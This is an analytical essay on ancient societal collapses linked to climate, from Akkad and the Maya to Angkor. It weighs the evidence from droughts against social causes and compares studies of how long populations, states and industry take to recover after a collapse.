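After every well-documented collapse that researchers have linked to climate, most survivors kept farming. They lost palaces, cities, long-distance trade and, in a few places, writing. Some of these returned within a century and others never did. Writers on climate and collapse discuss six cases most often. In nearly all of them, the evidence that the climate changed is stronger than the evidence that the change caused the collapse.

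### Egypt and the Akkadian Empire, around 2200 BC

Sargon of Akkad united Mesopotamia, roughly modern Iraq, in about 2330 BC, and his empire collapsed about 180 years later. In 1993 the archaeologist Harvey Weiss and colleagues blamed drought. They found that people had left the city of Tell Leilan, in the rain-fed north, around 2200 BC and stayed away for about 300 years. Other researchers later found unusually large amounts of desert dust from about the same time in mud from the Gulf of Oman and in a stalagmite from northern Iran.

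However, settlements in some nearby areas multiplied soon after Leilan emptied, which is hard to explain if the whole region had dried out. The south was less exposed to drought because its farmers irrigated their fields from rivers. The kings of Ur ruled most of the south within about 40 years of the empire's end, and scribes went on writing in Akkadian for another 2,000 years.

Egypt's Old Kingdom, the state that built the great pyramids, broke up after King Pepi II died in about 2184 BC. In *Collapse, environment, and society*, the geographer Karl Butzer (2012) writes that about twenty powerless kings followed within two decades. Rival provinces then fought until a dynasty from Thebes reunited the country between about 2040 and 2016 BC, but provincial governors kept much of their power until about 1850 BC.

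Low Nile floods may have triggered the breakdown of the Egyptian state. Butzer's evidence comes from Lake Turkana in Kenya, whose main river rises in Ethiopian mountains with a climate like the Blue Nile's. The lake shrank around 2400 BC and its river was very weak around 2100 BC, but these dates are approximate, and Butzer calls the link possible but unproven. PreventionWeb's *Climate and drought lessons from Ancient Egypt* reports that pollen and charcoal from the Nile Delta also record a huge drought about 4,200 years ago. The state was already weak by then. Its kings had exempted more and more good farmland from tax to support temples for the dead, and they had lost a profitable trade when the Akkadians destroyed the port of Byblos.

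It is not clear how many Egyptians starved. Ankhtifi, a provincial governor, claimed in his tomb inscription that people ate their own children. Butzer takes the inscription seriously because lists of disasters were not yet a literary convention. Kemp, in an essay for Aeon, thinks Ankhtifi exaggerated to glorify his rule, and points out that ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common in this period. Both could be right if the hunger was severe but short. *Dynamics of Catastrophic Collapse and Recovery of Egyptian Civilization 2200-2000 BC* (2003) puts the famine and disorder at about 40 years, after which officials restored order province by province. Many farmers may therefore have recovered 70 years or more before Egypt had a single king again.

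Too much rain could also drive people out. *Precise chronology of hydrological changes at ∼4.2 kyr in Central China* uses a stalagmite to reconstruct rainfall in the middle Yangtze valley, home of the Shijiahe culture. Its people changed their way of life during dry periods, but they left the region when rainfall rose above 1,000 millimetres a year, about 3,900 years ago.

### The Indus cities

Mohenjo-daro, Harappa and other cities in what is now Pakistan and northwest India flourished between about 2500 and 1900 BC. Nature Asia's *Climate change* (2025) describes a study in which Vimal Mishra and colleagues combined climate simulations with evidence from two caves and five lakes. Average rainfall fell by 10 to 20% between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago. The researchers identified four droughts in that period, each lasting more than 85 years and affecting 65 to 91% of the region. From about 4,500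 years ago, people settled closer to the Indus River, probably because they could no longer rely on rain.

The timing supports a slow decline better than a sudden one. Archaeologists usually date the start of the cities' decline to about 3,900 years ago, but the last drought, which lasted 113 years, began about 3,530 years ago. It could have ended city life but came too late to have started the decline. The first drought began about 4,450 years ago, early in the cities' most prosperous period, so the cities evidently survived at least one drought of this length.

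Over several centuries, people abandoned the large Indus cities and stopped using the Indus script, which nobody has deciphered. Many moved to villages in the Himalayan foothills and on the plains between the Yamuna and the Ganges, and they grew a wider range of crops. Nobody knows whether the total population fell. Large cities reappeared in northern India around 600 BC, mostly farther east. The oldest readable, securely dated inscriptions in an Indian language are from the third century BC, about 1,600 years after the Indus cities began to empty.

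### The Late Bronze Age and the Greek centuries without writing

Around 1200 BC the states of the eastern Mediterranean depended on one another for copper, grain and especially tin, which they needed for bronze and imported mainly from Afghanistan. Most of these states fell within a few decades. Kemp and the archaeologist Eric Cline examine the collapse in a chapter of *Perspectives on Public Policy in Societal-Environmental Crises* (Izdebski, Haldon and Filipkowski, 2022).

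Sediments and stalagmites record a drought of 150 to 300 years that stretched from northern Italy to Iran, though its severity varied from place to place. The most precise date comes from the Hittite Empire in modern Turkey. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* cites a study of juniper tree rings that found a drought of several years around the time the empire fell, with the worst of it from about 1198 to 1196 BC.

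Kemp and Cline think several problems reinforced one another. Poor harvests led to fighting over food. People from ruined cities turned to raiding and piracy, which ruined more cities. As trade shrank, governments lost revenue and could do less about these problems. Earthquakes struck the region repeatedly over about 50 years, and some cities may have had uprisings. This chain of events is plausible, but nobody can date the fall of each city well enough to test it. Megiddo, in modern Israel, has dozens of radiocarbon dates, yet estimates of when it was destroyed still range from about 1177 BC to 1130 BC or later.

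The survivors fared very differently. The trading city of Ugarit lay empty for centuries, while the Phoenician ports to the south took over its trade. A branch of the Hittite royal family went on ruling at Carchemish in Syria. Assyria held out at first, then lost territory for almost 200 years before it recovered in the ninth century BC by conquering its neighbours.

Egypt's monarchy survived, but the state was weakened. According to Butzer, grain prices rose to eight times their normal level, and occasionally to 24 times, and royal craftsmen went on strike in 1156 BC because they had not received their food or wages. Prices fell quickly between about 1100 and 1070 BC, so the famine was over within about a century. But the high priests had taken control of the south, and foreign dynasties later ruled the country. Egypt did not have a strong native government again until 664 BC, almost 500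 years after the trouble began. After the Old Kingdom collapsed, Egypt had reunified in less than 200 years. Butzer attributes the difference partly to the later priests and generals, who showed little interest in restoring the old order, though this explanation would be hard to prove.

In Greece, fires destroyed most of the palaces. Clerks had used the Greek script of the time, Linear B, mainly to record taxes and stores, so when the palaces fell nobody had a reason to learn it. People went on speaking Greek, farming and worshipping some of the same gods, and they learned to make iron tools. The population fell sharply, perhaps by half or more in some regions, although this estimate relies on counts of abandoned sites, which are a rough guide. The Greeks had no writing for about 400 years, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet around 800 to 750 BC. Cities and population grew quickly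 in the eighth century BC, but the palace states never came back.

### The western Roman Empire

Of the six collapses, the western Roman Empire's has the weakest evidence for a link with climate. Kemp includes the empire among the states that fairly small climate changes seem to have helped bring down, but the best-documented change came too late. More than a century of unusual cold began with volcanic eruptions in AD 536 and the following years, 60 years after the last western emperor lost his throne. Some historians think drought in Central Asia had earlier driven the Huns west, and that the Huns then drove other peoples across the Roman frontier, but there is little evidence for why the Huns moved. Civil wars, invasions and the loss of North Africa's taxes to the Vandals explain much of the collapse without climate as a cause.

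The cold and a plague that began in 541 may have done more to delay the recovery than to cause the collapse. Britain was one of the worst-hit provinces. Within a few decades of the end of Roman rule, its towns emptied, coins went out of everyday use and potters stopped using the wheel. Local minting resumed only about two centuries later. In Italy and Gaul the towns shrank, but the Church kept Latin writing alive, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted until 1453.

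Western Europe's population probably returned to its Roman level around the year 1000, though population estimates for both periods are rough. Charlemagne ruled much of the old western empire by 800, but his grandsons divided it. Ancient Rome had reached a million people, and no city in western Europe did so again until London in about 1800.

### The Classic Maya

The Maya kingdoms of the southern lowlands, in modern Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, declined over about three centuries, from around 750 to 1050. According to Kemp's Aeon essay, the death rate rose by only 10 to 15%, and Maya writing, trade and city life continued until after the Spanish arrived.

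The best-dated drought record comes from the drier north. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stalagmite that added a visible layer every year. Rain in dry years contains more of a heavy form of oxygen, which ends up in the stone. About a dozen samples from each layer show whether the summer rains failed that year.

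Researchers found eight droughts of three years or more in the Maya region between 871 and 1021. One lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, whereas the longest drought in local written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten. The dates are accurate to within six years. A single failed rainy season would have ruined the maize, beans and squash that people mainly ate. In the colonial period, famines after droughts reduced the Maya population by an estimated 20 to 50%.

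Even so, two northern cities fared differently. Uxmal's last dated inscription is from 907, during a period of about 25 years that included three multi-year droughts. Its political system ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. Chichén Itzá, to the east, flourished in the late 900s, possibly because it collected tribute over a wide area and could trade for maize. It declined between about 1025 and 1050, during another long drought. Archaeologists still dispute the dates for both cities, so their histories may match the droughts less closely than described here.

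Other recent work weakens the link further south. In *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025) analysed ancient leaf waxes, which preserve a chemical record of rainfall, from the southwest lowlands. They found no strong sign of local drought, according to Biogeosciences' *New BG Letter* (2025), although the population declined there too. They suggest social, political or regional causes. Drought elsewhere could still have harmed the area by disrupting trade or sending refugees there.

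The archaeologist Claire Ebert and colleagues found that people left some cities when the rain returned, rather than when it failed, because the countryside was productive again and they no longer needed the cities' shared systems (reported in Pittwire, 2025). If so, an empty city may be a sign that life was improving elsewhere.

*Persistent Places in the Maya Lowlands* (2025) reports that some Maya farmers continued to use one group of wetland fields throughout the period. In the north, Mayapán became a new regional capital around 1200 and lasted until about 1450, when it fell in a civil conflict. *Drought-Induced Civil Conflict Among the Ancient Maya* (Kennett, Masson and colleagues, 2022) links that conflict to drought. The southern lowlands have never regained their former population. Petén, the part of Guatemala at their centre, has fewer than a million people today, well below most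 estimates for the Classic period.

### Angkor

Angkor, in modern Cambodia, was the capital of the Khmer Empire, and 700,000 to 900,000 people may have lived there in the thirteenth century. They depended on a huge network of canals and reservoirs. Buckley and colleagues (2010) used tree rings from Vietnam to show that decades-long droughts alternated with extremely heavy monsoons in the fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries. Floods damaged the canals or filled them with sediment, which would have made the next drought harder to manage.

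Historians traditionally date the end of Angkor to 1431, when an army from the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya took the city. But Penny and colleagues (2019) studied sediment from the moat around the city centre and found that activity in the centre had been declining for more than a century before the invasion. At least part of the elite had therefore begun to leave by about the start of the first long drought. Growing sea trade with China may have attracted them south, towards modern Phnom Penh, where later kings had their capitals.

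After Angkor's collapse, the Khmer kept their language, script and religion, and monks kept using the temple of Angkor Wat. But the Khmer stopped building stone temples on that scale and lost most of their empire to their neighbours. No Cambodian city matched Angkor's population until the twentieth century.

### One collapse, several recovery times

The table shows roughly how long each measure took to return. Many of the dates are uncertain by decades, and the population figures are even less certain.

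| Case and starting date | Large state | Cities | Writing | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkadian Empire, about 2150 BC | About 40 years in the south | Continued in the south; about 300 years at Tell Leilan | Continued | Unknown |
| Old Kingdom Egypt, about 2180 BC | 140 to 165 years; about 330 for full central control | Continued | Continued | Unknown |
| Indus cities, about 1900 BC | About 1,600 years, if they had formed one at all | About 1,300 years | About 1,600 years, in a new script | Unknown |
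| New Kingdom Egypt, about 1150 BC | Almost 500 years | Continued | Continued | Unknown |
| Greece, about 1200 BC | Palace states never returned | 400 to 500 years | 400 to 450 years, in a new script | Probably 400 to 500 years |
| Western Roman Empire, AD 476 | About 325 years, briefly; never over its full territory | About 1,300 years for a city of a million | Continued, but nearly vanished in Britain | About 500 years |
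| Southern Maya lowlands, about AD 800 | Never on the same scale | Never on the same scale | Continued, mainly in the north | Not yet, after more than 1,000 years |
| Angkor, AD 1431 | Never on the same scale | About 550 years for a city as large | Continued | Unknown |

The gap between measures of recovery is especially clear in a seventh case, Mesopotamia after the Arab conquest of the 630s. By Butzer's account, the state recovered within about a century, and from 750 the region was the centre of the powerful Abbasid Empire. But floods after 628 had wrecked many of the irrigation canals, and the new rulers' canals watered less than half the previous area. After a modest recovery, the irrigation system broke down again, and nobody rebuilt it until the twentieth century. Recovery therefore took about one century for the state and nearly thirteen for irrigation.

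According to Butzer, Mesopotamia's canals took a lot of labour to maintain and far more to rebuild. When they failed, farming became impossible over large areas, and many villagers turned to herding. Egyptian farmers could still grow crops with little artificial irrigation because the Nile flooded their fields naturally, although they fed fewer people that way. In southern Europe, farmers who returned to abandoned land needed only modest help from their neighbours to start again. The speed of recovery depended partly on whether small groups could restart production without the state, which would be very difficult in a society that relies on electricity grids and piped water.

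### Caracol: two droughts, one breakdown

The Maya city of Caracol, in modern Belize, helps to distinguish how severe a drought is from how vulnerable people are to it. More than 100,000 people lived there at its height. Chase and Chase (2014), in *Path Dependency in the Rise and Denouement of a Classic Maya City*, describe farm terraces that covered more than 130 square kilometres. The residents depended entirely on rain and stored much of it in reservoirs.

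The region's drought history comes largely from stalagmites, which Iannone, Chase and Chase (2016) value because scientists can date them very accurately. Princeton University's *Historians to climate researchers* (2018) reports that the city of Caracol expanded after each drought. In *History meets palaeoscience*, Haldon, Mordechai and colleagues (2018) use Caracol to argue that climate researchers need historians and archaeologists to interpret their findings.

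Kemp draws on the same research to compare two similar droughts at Caracol. The city showed few signs of trouble during the first, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. By then the city had been through a century of warfare, and the elite had changed its policies and widened the divide between rich and ordinary households, which had earlier owned many of the same imported goods and ritual items. Haldon and colleagues conclude that war and social change did more than drought to end the city.

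If the two droughts really were similar, drought alone can't explain why the city broke down only once. The comparison doesn't show which other change was decisive. Caracol's terraces eventually covered the landscape, which left less room to expand, and many of its trading partners were failing at the same time. War may also have been partly a response to drought. The effects of drought probably depended on other conditions in many other places too. Daniel James, who led the stalagmite study, says in Eos' *Major Droughts Coincided with Classic Maya Collapse* that the effect on each Maya site would have depended on its resilience at the time.

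### How much of a collapse does climate explain?

Butzer thinks many writers are too quick to blame climate, and he calls much of the alarmist literature that appeals to history "poorly focused, simplistic, and unhelpful". In the collapses he studied, mainly from Egypt, Mesopotamia and Ethiopia, trouble usually began with institutions failing through corruption, incompetent rulers or disputed successions. Civil war or invasion mattered as much as climate. He also argues that collapse is rarely abrupt and usually follows decades or centuries of economic decline.

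His disagreement with climate researchers is smaller than this suggests. He accepts that climate shocks helped to trigger several of the breakdowns, including both of Egypt's, but disagrees about how much the shocks explain.

When droughts are common and dates are vague, a drought that coincides with a collapse is weak evidence that it caused the collapse. James and colleagues found eight multi-year droughts in 150 years, or about one every 19 years. If archaeologists can date the end of a city only to within 25 years either way, they will nearly always find a drought in that 50-year window, whatever ended the city. Better drought records alone won't solve this problem, because the archaeological dates also have to improve.

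Researchers who start from famous ruins also tend to miss the societies that coped. Among the case studies published with his paper, Butzer counts two more collapses, the Maya and Norse Greenland, and four societies that adapted without breaking down, including Iceland and Cyprus. Western Europe had extreme weather for about three centuries after 1280, as well as the Black Death. It went through famines, revolts and wars, but farmers and merchants gradually changed how they produced and distributed food, and society as a whole did not collapse.

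But Butzer's method has a similar weakness. Corruption and succession disputes are also common in states that survive, so finding them before a collapse is little better evidence of its cause than finding a drought. Written sources also come mostly from officials and priests, who recorded court quarrels in far more detail than rainfall. A fair test would compare societies that had different governments but similar droughts, and societies that had similar governments but different droughts. Caracol offers a rare comparison of the first kind, but it is only one city.

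### Rapa Nui, a collapse that probably never happened

For years, Rapa Nui (Easter Island) was the most famous example of a society that destroyed itself by ruining its environment. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond argued that before Europeans first arrived in 1722, the islanders had cut down their forest, partly to move their giant statues, and then starved and fought until most of them were dead.

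Easter Island's forest did disappear, although rats that ate the palm nuts probably helped. Later evidence contradicts the supposed fall in population. Radiocarbon dates suggest that islanders kept building and using their stone platforms until after Europeans arrived. In 2024, researchers mapped the island's rock gardens from satellite images and estimated that they could have supported only about 4,000 people, far fewer than the 15,000 or more in some accounts of the collapse. That year, geneticists also studied the remains of 15 islanders who had lived since about 1670. They found no sign of a crash in the 1600s and inferred that the population had grown until the 1860s.

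Peruvian slave raiders then took perhaps a third or more of the islanders, and smallpox and other diseases killed many of the rest. Kemp's Aeon essay puts the population in 1877 at 111. The older story is still told, and *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* includes the island in its list of past collapses. Deforestation did happen and must have made life harder, but people adapted by growing crops among stones that kept the soil moist and sheltered the plants from wind.

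### What regional collapses cannot show

Neighbours that had not collapsed helped with many of these recoveries. The Greeks got their alphabet from the Phoenicians, and missionaries from Rome and Ireland brought Latin writing back to much of England. An Egyptian king sent grain to the Hittites during a famine in about 1210 BC. People could also leave, as the Indus farmers did by moving east. In a global collapse, there would be no unaffected region to send food or teach lost skills, so even the longest recovery times in the table might be too short.

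The climate changes linked to past collapses were also milder than the present one. Kemp notes that climate variations over the last 5,000 years or so have tended to be small and regional. The Indus region warmed by about 0.5°C over 2,000 years, less than half the global warming since industrialisation. Past droughts also eventually ended, but the warming from carbon dioxide will last far longer than any of these recoveries took.

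Ancient societies may have been easier to repair because most of their people were farmers who could live without the state. In his Aeon essay, Kemp writes that people looted and set fires during New York's 1977 blackout, whereas most of the city's residents in 1877 would hardly have noticed a loss of electricity. He also points out that no ancient state left nuclear weapons behind when it fell.

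Modern societies have some advantages over past ones. Butzer argues that modern states have more administrative experience, better information and more educated citizens. Printed books exist in millions of copies across the world, whereas Linear B disappeared when a few palaces burned. These advantages might well help a country avoid collapse, but it is less certain how many of them would remain after one.

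None of these societies was industrial. Their histories show that farmers can rebuild cities, states and writing, sometimes after more than a thousand years, but give no direct evidence of how long it would take to rebuild factories and power stations.

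## How quickly did past populations and states recover across many cases?

Because studies of famous collapses tend to leave out the societies that coped, several research groups have compared dozens or hundreds of cases. Their main figures range from about a century to 2,500 years, largely because some groups measured populations and others measured states or social complexity.

### Population curves from radiocarbon dates

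Nobody counted people for most of the past, so archaeologists estimate population from dated remains. Living things take up a little radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die. Laboratories use this to date a burnt seed or a bone to a range of likely years. Researchers then add up the ranges for all the dates in a region. The total, called a summed probability distribution, is higher for periods that left more datable material. Researchers assume these periods had more people, because more people light more fires and throw away more bones.

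In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the dates from 16 such studies, which cover six continents and 30,000 years. For each region, they fitted a curve of steady exponential growth and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from a population growing at that rate. The simulations give the range within which the real curve could vary by chance. A downturn starts when the real curve drops below this range and ends when it returns to it.

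They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

| Length of downturn | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years or less | 47 | 31% |
| Between 50 and 100 years | 30 | 19% |
| 100 to 500 years | 48 | 31% |
| More than 500 years | 29 | 19% |

Half of the downturns in the study were over within a century, although Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* says the study shows that most declines took 100 to 500 years to recover from and the longest about 2,000. The 2,000-year figure comes from a Near Eastern downturn that began about 8,200 years ago and took 2,070 years just to reach its lowest point.

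The end of a downturn is also not the same as a full recovery. In 86% of cases, the curve was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, and the next downturn often began before it got back there. Riris and colleagues score recovery with this formula:

recovery score = 2 × drop ÷ (drop + remaining gap) − 1

Suppose the curve falls from 100 to 60 and has recovered to 90 by the time the downturn ends. The drop is 40 and the remaining gap is 10, so the score is (2 × 40)/(40 + 10) − 1, or 0.6. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The median score was 0.64, equivalent to regaining a little over three-quarters of the loss.

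Most of the losses were also far smaller than those in a global collapse. Only about a third of the downturns involved a drop of more than half, and the median drop in downturns caused by climate was about a fifth. Larger losses take much longer to recover from. At 0.2% growth a year, a population needs about 110 years to make up a 20% loss, but about 1,150 years to make up a 90% loss.

### Did frequent downturns make recovery easier?

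Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and regained more of what they lost. Frequency explained about 46% of the variation in how well populations withstood downturns and 29% in how well they recovered. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, but were also more resilient overall. The type of cause made no clear difference. According to Bournemouth University (2024), the disturbances included eruptions, wars and colonialism. However, 65 of the 154 downturns had no clear cause.

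The study's measure of frequency could produce some of this result by itself. It divides each downturn's place in its region's sequence (first, second and so on) by that downturn's length. A region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 400. Short downturns are likely to be shallow, since the population has little time to fall, so shallow downturns would tend to count as "frequent" even if experience made no difference. Dividing the number of downturns in a region by the length of its whole record would be safer. On that measure, the regions that the study ranks highest and lowest differ only moderately, with about 1.7 downturns per thousand years in the Cape region of South Africa and 0.75 in Korea.

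The recovery score also leaves out time, so it measures how much a population regained rather than how fast. Another problem is that it treats a population that ends 10% above its old level the same as one that ends 10% below. Korea, the Caribbean and central China scored low partly because their populations grew well past their starting levels, and Riris and colleagues accept that people there probably recovered faster than normal. Their statistical model allows for differences between regions, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

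All radiocarbon curves share some further weaknesses. Archaeologists date more material where they have money to dig or where someone is building a road. Older remains are less likely to survive, and people who move camp can leave more hearths than people who stay put. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has also varied, which bunches dates into some centuries and thins them in others. Riris and colleagues pooled dates of similar age from the same site, so that one heavily studied village could not dominate a region, and they ignored dips lasting ten years or less.

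These steps can't make up for missing data. In *Sparse radiocarbon data confound culture-climate links in late pre-columbian amazonia*, Riris had earlier criticised other researchers for using too few radiocarbon dates to claim that intensive farming made Amazonian societies vulnerable to climate change. Critics of a study by Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) went further and argued that no accurate measure of population exists for North America between about 15,000 and 11,700 years ago.

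Riris and colleagues also included only regions where earlier researchers had found a downturn. This leaves out places like an upland site in northern Ireland where people stayed through all the climate swings of the last thousand years (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022, *Bucking the trend*). If many populations rarely suffered downturns because they coped well, leaving them out would exaggerate the benefit of frequent downturns.

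### How long complexity took to build

Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, measured how long regions took to go from simple to complex societies. They used Seshat, a database that describes societies in 35 regions century by century. Each society gets a complexity score based on nine measures of features such as size, levels of administration, and the use of writing and money. The measures tend to rise together, and a single score captures 77% of the variation in them.

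The regions became complex at very different dates. Wand and Hoyer therefore shifted each region's history so that year zero was the century in which it first passed a certain middling score. They then fitted one S-shaped curve to all the regions together:

complexity at time *t* = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))

Here *b* is the low level at which societies start, *a* + *b* is the high level at which they end, *c* is how steeply they rise, and *d* is the midpoint. The rise took about 2,500 years.

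The figure of 2,500 years depends heavily on where one says the rise begins and ends, because an S-curve is nearly flat at both ends. On any such curve, going from 1% to 99% of the rise takes 56% longer than going from 5% to 95%. When Wand and Hoyer moved their cut-offs closer to the ends of the curve, the estimate grew to about 4,000 years. They also timed each region separately, which gave a median of 2,100 years. Wand's first version of the paper (2022), which used 18 regions instead of 23, gave an estimate of only about 800 years. The final version, *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (2024), keeps the figure of 2,500 years.

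The sample also has survivorship bias, because Wand and Hoyer dropped 12 of the 35 regions, including all those in Australia and Oceania, that never reached the middling score. The remaining 23 show how long the rise took where it happened, but not how likely it was to happen. The dropped regions had about 600 years of data on average, compared with nearly 6,000 for the others, so some may have had records too short to include the rise.

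The rise was also less smooth than the curve. In *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) found long periods of little change in the same database, broken by short bursts. Wand and Hoyer found no region that went all the way from low to high complexity under one continuous set of institutions. Most regions also took ideas from their neighbours or were conquered by a more complex society. Wand and Hoyer cite an estimate that, where states arose without a neighbour to copy, the first state appeared an average of about 3,400 years after people adopted farming.

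The complexity score favours societies with writing or money, so a large, well-organised society without either would perhaps score too low. Experts also know far more about societies that left texts. *The two types of society* notes that nineteenth-century scholars ranked societies on a single ladder with their own at the top, and that critics have found later schemes too simple as well. Other studies of complexity provide little check on Seshat because many of them use it. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, counts eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

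For recovery, 2,500 years is probably too pessimistic in one way, because it measures how long people took to develop complex societies for the first time. Survivors would already have crops, metals and the idea of writing. Greece regained cities and writing within about 500 years. But the figure is probably also too optimistic, because survivors of a global collapse would have no neighbours more advanced than themselves to learn from. The data also end before industrialisation, so the top of the curve is a pre-industrial state.

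### Do states become more fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues used survival analysis to study how long states lasted. Medical researchers use this method to study the risk of death at different ages. For each age, the team asked what share of the states that had reached it ended soon afterwards.

If age made no difference, a state's risk of ending each year would stay the same. With a constant risk of 0.5% a year, for example, states would last 200 years on average, 61% would reach their hundredth year, and 14% would reach their four-hundredth. Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the risk rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off. People's risk of dying rises much more steeply with age, doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to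 collapse* (2023).

Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in two datasets, one covering 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and the other covering 291 societies from Seshat. But an earlier study of 42 empires found a constant risk. Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found the same using data compiled by Kemp, and cites work by Anders Sandberg with a similar conclusion. A moderate rise in risk would be hard to detect with a few dozen cases, so the larger study deserves more weight.

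Its data could still make states appear to age even if they did not. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, included a state in the first set only if its institutions could function without relying on a ruler's charisma. Many short-lived empires would fail that test, and historians are less likely to have recorded them. Both effects would make young states look safer than they were. The levelling-off after 200 years could also be partly due to survivorship, since the weakest states would have ended by then.

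A more basic difficulty is that Kemp's end dates cover complete collapses, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and coups that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* reports that the ageing pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, but this still doesn't separate collapses from changes of government. The database also leaves out the Maya, the Indus cities and Rapa Nui, which are among the best-known cases of collapse, because Kemp was unsure whether they counted as states or when they began and ended. It has no data on how long recovery took.

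### Why some crises did little damage

Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, compared 169 past crises from another part of the Seshat project. For each crisis, they counted how many of 13 bad outcomes occurred, such as civil war, assassination, mass death or the break-up of the state. Some crises had many of these outcomes and a few had none. Environmental shocks did not reliably lead to the worst results. The Ottoman Empire survived decades of cold, famine and plague. The Russian monarchy fell without a major environmental shock.

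Hoyer and colleagues argue that three pressures make a society vulnerable: ordinary people get poorer, too many ambitious people compete for too few positions of power, and the state runs short of money and public trust. China's Qing dynasty (1644–1911) is their clearest example. Its early rulers got through serious droughts and floods with the help of state granaries. Similar shocks in the nineteenth century hit a country with less farmland per person, corrupt granary officials and many educated men who had failed the civil service exams. One of those men led the Taiping rebellion, among the deadliest civil wars in history.

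In two of their other cases, the state and the population fared differently. Parts of the Ottoman Empire lost half or more of their people between the 1580s and 1630s, yet the state put down its rebels and survived. Monte Albán, a city in southern Mexico, lost its power in the ninth century while other towns in the same valley grew, including some in its driest parts. Many residents had probably just moved. A list of states that ended would include Monte Albán but miss the Ottoman disaster, while a good population curve for each region might show the Ottoman losses but not Monte Albán's fall.

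This explanation is plausible, but Hoyer and colleagues have not yet shown how much the three pressures matter across the whole database, though they say work to measure this is under way. They illustrate the argument with three cases chosen to show how much outcomes vary. The severity score is crude because it counts an assassination as heavily as mass death. And because the database is built around crises, it probably misses many societies that handled a drought well enough to avoid a crisis.

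In a 2021 review of research on climate and past societies, 77% of studies emphasised catastrophe and only 10% resilience, according to Grist's *Climate change has toppled some civilizations but not others. Why?* (2024). Kemp's later book *Goliath's Curse* blames inequality for making societies fragile, according to the review *The People's History of Collapse*.

### Would modern society recover more slowly?

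If experiencing earlier downturns helps societies recover from later ones, as Riris and colleagues' results suggest, modern industrial society might recover from a global collapse more slowly than past societies did, because it has never been through one. Existential Crunch draws this conclusion, but the evidence for it is weak, even apart from the problems with how Riris and colleagues measured the frequency of downturns.

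Riris and colleagues suggest that practice helps because survivors learn more about their land, strengthen their ties with other communities and pass on habits that worked, though they call this speculation. Smallholders who regularly deal with failed rains have much of this local, practical knowledge, and they would make up a large share of the survivors of many global collapses. Engineers have experience of restoring power after storms and wars, but they have nearly always had spare parts and fuel from somewhere that was still working. Past practice might therefore help survivors restore their population much more than their industry.

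Another possibility is that nobody learned anything, and the survivors would look more resilient on average because the most fragile communities disappeared in the early downturns. This selection needs many separate communities, some of which fail while others last, so it would do little to prepare a single connected global economy for its first collapse.

Riris and colleagues point to a parallel in ecology. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* reports that forests regrew faster in regions with a longer history of disturbance, but warns against applying this to the damage people do to forests today, which is mostly unlike natural disturbance.

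Repeated crises can also weaken a society. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest had crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the last. Scheffer and colleagues see this as a warning sign, because many systems recover more slowly as they approach a breakdown. The Pueblo case shows that experience of past crises doesn't guarantee a quicker recovery, though it doesn't refute Riris and colleagues' average. Scheffer's team say in a University of Exeter statement that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

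## How long would it take to rebuild an industrial society?

Estimates of how long survivors would take to rebuild industry range from about 100 to 33,000 years. Few people have tried to work out a figure, and they have only one industrial revolution to base it on.

### Adding up the stages of history

Florian Jehn, who writes the online research review Existential Crunch, assumes the worst case short of extinction, in which survivors start again as hunter-gatherers. He divides the recovery into three steps and estimates how long each took in the past.

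| Step | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to settled farming | About 2,000 years, or 500 after a partial setback | Past population downturns and the first farmers of the Near East |
| Farming to pre-industrial states | About 2,500 years | The rise of complexity in 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial states to today's rich countries | About 500 years | The share of workers employed in farming since 1300 |

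The steps add up to about 5,000 years. Jehn also calculates a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years by drawing random values for each step and adding them. The range extends further above 5,000 years than below it because he allows a small chance that the first step takes a very long time.

Part of Jehn's evidence for how long the first step takes, from foraging to farming, is very weak. Jehn uses the length of the population downturns that Riris and colleagues identified, reasoning that a population recovering from a downturn is moving to a form of organisation that can feed more people. But a population can regain its numbers without changing how it lives. Riris and colleagues count 24 downturns from more than 11,000 years ago, when hardly anyone farmed, and most of the people who came through them were still foragers afterwards. Many later downturns happened to people who already farmed.

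A review by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder is better evidence. Jehn cites it for the finding that people in the Near East took about 2,000 years to get from early attempts at farming to established farming. But they had to domesticate wild plants, which survivors with seed from modern crops would not have to do. Where the climate allowed farming, those survivors might complete this first step in a few seasons. The 2,000-year figure is reasonable only if modern crops had died out.

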